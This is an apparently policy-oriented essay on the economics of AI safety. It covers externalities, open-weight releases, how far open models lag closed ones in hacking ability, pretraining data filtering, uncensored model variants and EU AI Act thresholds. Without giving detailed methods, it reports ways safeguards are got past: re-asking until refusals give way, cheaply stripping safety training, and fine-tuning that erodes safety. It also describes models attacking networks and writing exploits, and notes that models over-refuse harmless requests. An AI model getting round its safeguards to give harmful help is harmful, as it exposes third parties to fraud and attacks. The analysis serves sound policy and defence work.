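Real client firms probably include both kinds. A company that sells hospitals a tool for checking drug doses may keep testing until errors are rare enough, whichever model it started with. A small shop that adds a chatbot to its website may have one employee test it for a week and then stop. A weak rule is more likely to backfire with firms like the shop, especially if the developer has fixed its terms in advance. This is a reason to be cautious about legal duties that fall only on firms that modify models.

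Both models are simple, and neither paper tests its predictions on real contracts. In both, making the developer do more doesn't reduce total safety, at least until the requirement is so strict that a company leaves the market. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum requirement for the developer increases the combined gains of companies and customers whenever the client firms are also investing. Unlike the race model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, neither model includes rival developers racing to build a more capable system.

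### The cost that third parties bear

The developer and client firms in these models invest in safety because accidents cost them money or safer products earn more, but some harm doesn't affect their profits. If someone uses an image generator to make a fake intimate picture of a woman, she suffers the psychological and social damage, but the developer has already collected its fee. Bengio and colleagues use this kind of abuse as an example of a market failure, in which the cost of making a product is lower than its full cost to society.

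Such a cost is an externality, which Faivre and Cen define as a cost that falls on third parties without compensation and that market prices don't reflect. The incidence formula can't divide it. Buyers limit what they pay by threatening to go elsewhere, but the woman in the picture never bought anything, so she can't make that threat.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $1 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm to third parties. The safeguard is worth having, but it saves the developer money only if lawsuits, fines and lost customers would otherwise make the developer pay for more than a fifth of the harm. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies have less reason to invest in safeguards when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source.

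Liability can shift some of this cost back to the companies, but only if it covers harm that none of them already pays for. Tsoy shows this in an extension of the model. If the law moves part of the client firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. If the law adds a new liability, safety investment rises as long as training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the added cost mainly shrinks the business, which leaves less reason to invest in safety.

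Victims may still struggle to collect compensation. Bengio and colleagues note that it is often hard to connect a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks. Responsibility is also spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user, so each can blame the others.

A government could instead tax the harmful activity. If firms pass the tax on, the higher prices can help by discouraging customers from buying the harmful product. Faivre and Cen also mention tax credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks, which would lower careful developers' costs. But the ideal tax rate equals the harm done by one more unit of the activity, which nobody can measure well for rare disasters. The revenue also won't reach victims unless the law reserves it for them.

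These remedies are weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argued that developers stand to earn trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the economy, but would never have to pay for the deaths if it escaped control. The expert expected this to make them rush and spend too little on safety. Doing so also puts their own staff at risk, since each company's employees are third parties to the other companies' models.

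## Open-weight release and the safeguards it gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer apply most of its safeguards to the copies other people run, and it stops paying for those safeguards. The work and expense shift to whoever runs the copies. If nobody takes them on, third parties bear any resulting harm.

### Which safeguards survive in a downloaded copy

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | In a downloaded copy |
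|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Applies to every user | Present at first, but whoever runs the copy can remove it |
| Classifiers | Check every request | Work only if whoever runs the copy installs them |
| Monitoring | Lets the developer look for misuse | The developer has no record of what people do |
| Account bans | Shut out people who misuse the model | There is no account to ban |
| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who download the new version |
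| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible |

A developer that publishes weights can keep all of these safeguards on its own website and API. They cover customers who prefer a hosted model, but someone planning an attack can run a downloaded copy instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the developer's loss of control as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

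Refusal training is the only safeguard in the table that is included in the released weights, and an attacker may not need an uncensored version of the model to get past it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

If a model refuses a request half the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The provider of a closed service has a record of those attempts and could ban the account, but when an attacker runs a private copy of the model, only the attacker has the record.

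The ability to fix or withdraw a model matters most when someone finds a gap in its safeguards after release. In June 2026, Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off for everyone and later bring it back with a new classifier. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, anyone who wanted to exploit the reported gap could have kept the old version.

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had more safeguards before its weights were released than after. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners had access during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject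 malicious tasks.

Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and reuse them almost without conditions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After that, Z.ai's screening and monitoring could cover only its own service. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and knows its own safeguards far better than an outsider, but the result fits what AISI found with other open-weight models.

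### What the developer stops paying for

A developer still pays for refusal training and any testing before it publishes the weights. For copies that other people run, it doesn't pay to run classifiers or employ people to look for misuse, and it doesn't have to check identities or deal with complaints about false positives.

It doesn't pay for the computing power to run those copies either. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model, and each could decide which safeguards to add.

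Open-weight models are also much cheaper to use, but the missing safeguards can explain only a small part of the difference. AISI compared advertised prices for models of similar hacking ability:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |
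| Attack on a simulated network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
| Attack on a simulated network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |

The highest published figure for the extra computing power that safeguards use is OpenAI's, which works out to about 19 percent. If Opus 4.6's safeguards used that much and raised its price in proportion, removing them would cut the price of a task from $15.17 to about $12.75, still twice the price with GLM-5.2. At the 1 percent that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers, the saving would be 15 cents. The rest of the price gap must come from other factors, such as model size and the developers' profit margins.

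Organisations that run their own copy of an open-weight model take on the safeguarding work that the developer has dropped. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, testing and enforcing rules on use. A bank could run an open-weight classifier for a few hundred dollars per million checks, but it would also need people to review what it flags. A thousand companies running the same model would each have to set this up, whereas the developer of a closed model does it once for all its customers.

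Safeguards that depend on the person running the model can prevent an honest company's mistakes, but they do little against deliberate misuse, because a criminal has no reason to install a classifier. The harm from that misuse falls on third parties.

Firefox users are one example. When Firefox's programmers repair a security flaw, the repair can become public before users receive the update. An attacker who studies the repair can work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases. The model produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, can't ban anyone who does the same on a private copy. Firefox's makers could reduce the risk by shipping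 repairs faster, but they would then be paying to make up for a safeguard that Z.ai no longer provides.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The harm that an open release can add depends partly on how far the model lags behind closed ones. If an open-weight model reaches a score s on some test, its lag at release is

$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

where t_open is the day its weights became public and t_closed(s) is the first day on which a closed model scored at least s.

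In July 2026, AISI published estimates of AI models' hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required the knowledge of an expert with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

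AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking.

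AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The testers did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But AISI warned that it couldn't predict from this result whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

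Kimi K3 soon provided another comparison. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and published their UK AISI / CAISI assessment (2026) on July 23, four days before the weights were released.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
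| Flaws on which the model gained full control of the program, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so Kimi K3's one success suggests that it can attack small, poorly defended companies once it has access to their networks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the service-level safeguards on the closed US models to measure the models' full ability, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on.

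The assessment gives no lag in months, but in October, Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated one for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch AI's index, which combines several hacking tests, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the explanation is that open-weight models lag further in some abilities than in others. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gave an equivalent estimate of three months in October 2025. So Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly during a period when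 AISI found that the hacking lag had shrunk.

Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers. A US government adviser has accused the company of doing this with Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. If this conjecture is right, the classifiers not only stopped individual users but also slowed the spread of hacking ability to a rival's model.

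Measuring only on release days also makes open-weight models look less far behind than they are on an average day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No open-weight model had overtaken it by December 3, so the lag had grown by a day each day, to 93 days.

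Raschka compared open-weight models only with publicly available closed ones. A developer may have reached the same score months earlier with a model it kept private or offered to a few partners, and counting such models would lengthen the lag.

Small differences in score can also change the lag by months, because closed models improve in jumps. In Edwards and Emberson's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Compared with those two models alone, it was five months behind, because only Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it and the lag would have been more than eight months. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

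There is therefore no single figure for the lag. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the 2026 estimates, and the longer end is more likely for complete attacks than for separate tasks.

### How long restraint can keep a capability scarce

A closed developer can restrict a dangerous ability only until open-weight models roughly catch up. Suppose a developer withholds a new hacking model in January and the lag is six months. By July an attacker can download something similar, so withholding the January model no longer achieves much. At any given time, the developer's safeguards limit access only to abilities that closed models have gained in roughly the last six months.

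Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the defenders in Project Glasswing in April 2026. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. If they are right, the restriction gave defenders a head start of about five months.

The comparison is rough. If Lee and Barry counted back from around the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were published, the model had caught up with closed models from January or February, which were weaker than Mythos Preview. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks, but it may succeed less often. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting an open-weight rival as dangerous. Still, the head start clearly lasted months rather than years.

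Such a head start helps only if defenders use it. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. A hospital that updates its systems once a year may gain nothing from five months of restraint, even though Anthropic bore the full burden of it.

Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag by making their models less dangerous before release. They have to bear this part of the alignment tax in advance, because they can't add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

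### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information it has learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns the information, and removing the model's refusals then reveals much less.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail after much less fine-tuning.

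Filtering makes an attack harder but not impossible. Three hundred million tokens is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions used in pretraining, though an attacker would have to find that much relevant text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool found, so filtering works best against people who don't already have the documents they need.

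Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), both teams found that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering also reduced the unwanted ability more in Rathi and Radford's larger models. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the largest model they studied.

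Filtering also removes harmless text by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a classifier that caught 98 percent of the dangerous text but had a precision of 44 percent, so 56 percent of what it flagged was harmless. It removed over 8 percent of the training data, which means about 4.5 percent of all the data was harmless text removed by mistake. A classifier on a live service makes the same trade-off, but false positives in training data leave permanent gaps in the model's knowledge.

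Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this loss or make the protection last longer:

- Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous passages.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes confining dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training and then deleting those parameters. Methods of this kind can tolerate more mistakes in labelling the data.
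- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the data and also train the model at intervals to get *worse* at predicting the unwanted text.

Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Compared with filtering alone, their method forced an attacker to use over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The method slightly worsened the model's predictions on text it was supposed to learn, but the trade-off improved as models got larger.

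Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Results from language models may not apply to such models.

The developer pays for filtering once, and every copy of the weights then has the protection. But filtering also disadvantages people with a legitimate use for the missing knowledge. A closed developer can let a verified virologist past its classifiers, whereas a filtered model lacks the knowledge no matter who is using it. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, at considerable expense. Confining the knowledge to removable parameters might be cheaper, because one training run could produce both versions.

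### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot bore some of the alignment tax before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while trying to keep general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

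Moonshot used its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws to compare the model with a similar version trained without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
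| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which had come out three months earlier. Its score was 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3's and would have been 57.2 points higher without the cuts, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. If Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because it had learned from Claude's filtered answers, Moonshot overcame that weakness quickly.

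How much Moonshot's cuts protect the public depends partly on DeepSeek's score. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been the best open-weight model at hacking in this comparison, 4.8 points ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. As released, it was 4.7 points behind. The cuts lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 points, but an attacker who can switch to DeepSeek's model loses only 4.8. They would protect people more if DeepSeek made similar cuts.

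The figures do not show how long the reduction will last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. O'Brien and colleagues got their lasting protection by filtering the data before any training. Moonshot started from a finished model, so cuts to the later training could prevent new skills but could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. The 90.5 percent version also shows that more training on hacking can take the same base model further. Someone with the released weights could try this, and Moonshot's scores don't show how much effort it would take.

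The cuts' effect on general ability is also unclear. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent, so its coding remained strong. Only a score on the same test for the version without the cuts could show whether they weakened it. The hacking test is Moonshot's own, so its percentages can't be converted into months of lag or compared with the results from The Last Ones.

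The announcement is still unusual because Moonshot had to prepare a second version to make the comparison, and then publicised the weaker of the two results. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this part a frank account in what is otherwise mostly a list of improved test scores. Moonshot accepted a performance tax that its customers could avoid by choosing a rival's model.

### What open weights offer in return

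Open-weight models spare many users the drawbacks of closed ones. A hospital or court can run one on its own computers without sending confidential records to an outside company. AISI adds that users can adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing power.

Firms that download a model also have a copy that no provider can change or take away. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for nineteen days, every firm that had built a product on it had to find a substitute. A firm using a downloaded model would have kept working. Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 for a similar reason, after hosted models refused to read their attack logs.

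This independence is hard to achieve with the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Loading them alone would fill the memory of about 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most small firms would have to rent such a model from a hosting company, which would again handle their data and could stop offering the model. Smaller models are easier for firms to run themselves. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the best closed ones within a year.

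Open weights also benefit researchers, who need them to study what happens inside a model or how well a safeguard survives fine-tuning. AISI's team for making models more transparent relies on open weights. Safety research on open-weight models can also reduce the alignment tax for closed developers, who can use the published methods without paying for the research.

The benefits and dangers of open weights are hardest to separate in security. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should have strong tools, not only the partners that a closed developer selects. Moonshot makes a similar case for old software that gets little attention. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face says that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, considers this overstated.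 In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

Papadatos seems right about the organisations that are slowest to update, and the Firefox experiment supports him. But most of the benefits of open weights are unrelated to hacking or biology. A court that translates rulings needs privacy and a model that stays the same, and it would lose nothing if the developer had removed the instructions for attacking a browser. Filtering before release could therefore preserve most of these benefits, and the loss would fall mainly on security researchers and biologists.

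## Removing safety training from downloaded models

A developer pays for a model's safety training, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo it for far less. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. Most users of uncensored models don't pay even that, because one person can publish an altered copy for others to download.

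### How many uncensored models there are

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 uncensored models by September 2025. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with 17,104 models, most of which came up in similar searches, and used software to judge each one by its description, parent model and training data. It classed 11,598 as uncensored. Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 models in all, and the study didn't examine the rest, so there may be more uncensored ones.

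In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs counted original uncensored models separately from copies that other people had compressed or repackaged, usually to run them on home computers.

| Study | Period covered | Uncensored models | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | Not counted separately |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 of the total |
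| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals | 8,164 more |

The studies overlap, so adding their totals would count many models twice. Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total drops to 2,951, which is close to 10a Labs' 3,471, so there were probably a few thousand separately altered models by early 2026. People were publishing about 338 new ones a month by then, up from about 89 before November 2025, when the work became easier to automate. At that pace, the total would have nearly doubled by December.

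At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61 percent of them published only one. These numbers are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgements.

Sokhansanj also tested whether the altered models comply with unsafe requests. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives a compliance rate of 74.1 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for unaltered models. The published version revises these figures to 80.0 and 19.2 percent. They come from 20 altered and 5 unaltered models, each given 50 requests, not from all 8,608.

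Some of the 50 requests are unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, so the results for plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a script to defraud elderly people, are more informative. Altered models complied with more than 75 percent of these, compared with almost none for unaltered models.

Lin and colleagues got a similar result with 55 harmful questions. The 84 uncensored models they sampled answered 69 percent of them without refusing, compared with 23 percent for 22 ordinary models.

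### What download counts show about use

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but fewer than 8 percent had more than 10,000. A few very popular models raise the average. Three of them, all released by the French developer Mistral, account for almost a quarter of the downloads.

Nobody had removed the safeguards from those three models. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including models whose developers never added them. The download figures therefore combine two ways of avoiding the alignment tax, removing safety training and leaving it out from the start.

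Sokhansanj's search focused more closely on altered models, and the models it found had 43.1 million downloads in total. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Uncensored models are widely available, but they seem to make up a small part of what people download.

Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. A programmer who downloads a model to a newly rented computer every morning adds 365 downloads a year, while a website that downloads it once and serves 14,000 people adds one. Hugging Face's count leaves out copies people get from other platforms.

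WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, points out that it is also hard to find out what people do with a downloaded model, because the model can run offline.

Some people leave their computers open to the internet, which lets researchers count the models running on them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search that found 175,000 such machines running open models outside the safeguards of commercial platforms. About 23,000 of them produced most of the activity. The search didn't single out uncensored models, though, and it couldn't detect private machines. Download counts can show which models are popular and whether interest is growing, but not how many people use them or how much harm results.

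### People who want fewer refusals

Some people choose an uncensored model because ordinary ones refuse harmless requests. A court translator might want a model that summarises rulings about sexual violence without refusing or adding warnings. A security worker might want one that will read attack code.

The descriptions of uncensored models give some idea of the demand. Lin and colleagues found 5,056 models offering uncensored content in general, 3,446 for sexual role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding, 413 for offensive cybersecurity and 390 for medical advice and anatomy. They call all of these functions malicious, which seems too broad. A medical student can have a good reason to ask about lethal doses, and adults can legally write erotic fiction in many countries.

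Developers could reduce this demand by making their own models refuse fewer harmless requests. Sokhansanj suggests letting people adjust a model to their own values, so they don't feel they need a fully uncensored one. This would help the translator, but someone intent on fraud would still want the safeguards removed.

### People who want harmful help

10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware. The other 1,232 could have both legitimate and harmful uses.

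Lin and colleagues found a much lower share, judging 14 of 229 GitHub programs (6 percent) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. The two studies used different definitions and searches, so they don't show that malicious programs became more common. Neither percentage measures how many people use malicious programs, since a program may have thousands of users or none.

Lin and colleagues found other evidence of criminal interest in 32 posts about uncensored models on three underground forums. Some of the posts were from experienced users teaching beginners. The strongest evidence of actual harm concerns image generators, which all three studies mostly leave out. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

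A closed developer can check who someone is before relaxing its safeguards, but the publisher of an uncensored model relaxes them for everyone. A translator who downloads the model gets fewer mistaken refusals, but a fraudster can download the same file, and the fraudster's victims are harmed.

### Firms that weaken safeguards by accident

A client firm can weaken a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a travel agency trains a model on 5,000 harmless past customer conversations, only to make its chatbot sound like its staff. Afterwards the chatbot may also be more willing to help a stranger write a fraudulent email.

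*Unforgotten Safety* reports this effect in two older models after training on mathematics, film-review or programming data (*Unforgotten Safety* (2025)).

The effect also appears in newer models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three models' scores for harmful answers rose substantially after ordinary fine-tuning, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

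Fine-tuning a model on a hundred harmless examples can be enough to weaken its safety severely, according to earlier experiments cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Screening the training data for harmful content doesn't help, because the examples contain none. *DataShield* (2026) warns that the problem also affects commercial services that let customers fine-tune a developer's models. It found that fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests but had become more willing to comply with requests in general.

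In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training on ordinary harmless data reduced safety comparatively little in their experiments. The effect probably depends on the model and the data, so a firm can't know how much safety its model has lost without testing it.

A firm that doesn't test the model avoids the part of the alignment tax spent on checking and repairing it, but only because the firm doesn't realise that anything needs repair. Tsoy's model assumes that client firms' training adds to the developer's safety work, whereas these experiments show that such training can also undo some of that work.

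This group should be the easiest to help. The travel agency gains nothing from a chatbot that helps fraudsters, and its reputation could suffer. It could run the same safety test before and after fine-tuning, or put a cheap open-weight classifier in front of the chatbot. A developer that sells fine-tuning could run the test for all its customers.

### Do uncensored models lose general ability?

Removing safety training seems to make a model only slightly less capable, so the loss gives people little reason to keep the training. Sokhansanj cites earlier studies in which altered models did about as well as before on general tests. In Sokhansanj's own test, 2.6 percent of the altered models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6 percent were errors, while the unaltered models produced neither.

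That test used only unsafe requests, so it didn't measure whether the models became worse at tasks such as mathematics or translation. The claim that they keep their general ability relies on the earlier studies, and may not hold for every amateur's alteration. Compressing a model to fit on a home computer can also make it less accurate.

Users probably lose more by choosing a small model. In 10a Labs' data, 41 percent of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, at least 350 times as many. Someone who leaves a leading hosted model for one of these small ones may get fewer refusals but worse answers to everything else. This probably deters many people whose only complaint is that a harmless request is occasionally refused. It matters less to a well-funded criminal, who can rent enough chips to run a large model.

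### Hosting platforms' rules

Hugging Face could make the alignment tax harder to avoid by removing uncensored models or making them harder to find. Lin and colleagues say that publishing such models breaks the company's content policy, but that it acts only when users report one. Hugging Face had marked 16.5 percent of the uncensored models they found as unsuitable for all audiences. This label warns visitors but doesn't by itself remove the model.

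A large platform could check more models, though it would take time. Lin and colleagues estimate that a model takes at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, one computer could install all 17,104 of their candidates in about four months, and ten could do it in under two weeks, not counting testing. Deciding which models to remove is harder, because a rule strict enough to stop a fraudster would also affect the court translator.

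Deleting a model also does not remove the copies people have already made, including those on private computers. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for every original, often under other accounts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

A platform could affect far more models by acting against a few accounts that repackage them than by acting against the same number of typical producers. Three repackaging accounts published 52 percent of the copies that 10a Labs found. The benefit might not last, because other people could set up similar automated systems.

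### Licences

A developer can also restrict a model's use through its licence. Some licences forbid commercial use or certain harmful uses. Z.ai gave up most of this power when it released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence.

These conditions often fail in practice. Lin and colleagues identified 98 uncensored models behind 52 websites. The licences of 25 of those models barred commercial use, but 25 websites were using them commercially. These licences protected the developers' business interests more than public safety, but a safety condition would also require the developer to find the offender and pay for legal action.

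Licences work best against companies with a known address and something to lose. They could discourage a bank from removing a model's safeguards, but they are unlikely to stop an anonymous hobbyist or a criminal.

### Would a cheap modification reach the EU's threshold?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer. Someone who modifies the model can also become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

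A rule of thumb for the computing power used in training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If someone retrains the whole model, N is the same as before, so they would need more than a third as many tokens as the original training used.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's example models have between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. To make the threshold as easy to reach as possible, combine the largest of these sizes with the smallest amount of training. A third of 7.5 × 10²² is 2.5 × 10²². If each example has 1,000 tokens and the model sees it once, the results are:

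| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 100,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | About 11 million times too small |
| 100,000 examples | 100 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | About 11,000 times too small |
| Just enough to reach it | 1.1 trillion | 2.5 × 10²² | None |

A cheap modification would therefore fall far below the threshold. The Commission's earlier draft had a lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Even the job with 100,000 examples would have fallen short of that by a factor of about 1,300.

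The threshold is also hardest to reach for the most capable models. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, reaching it would cost about $25,000 for the small model above and $3.3 million for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The cost of removing the safeguards doesn't rise in the same proportion. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A $200 modification would fall far short of either.

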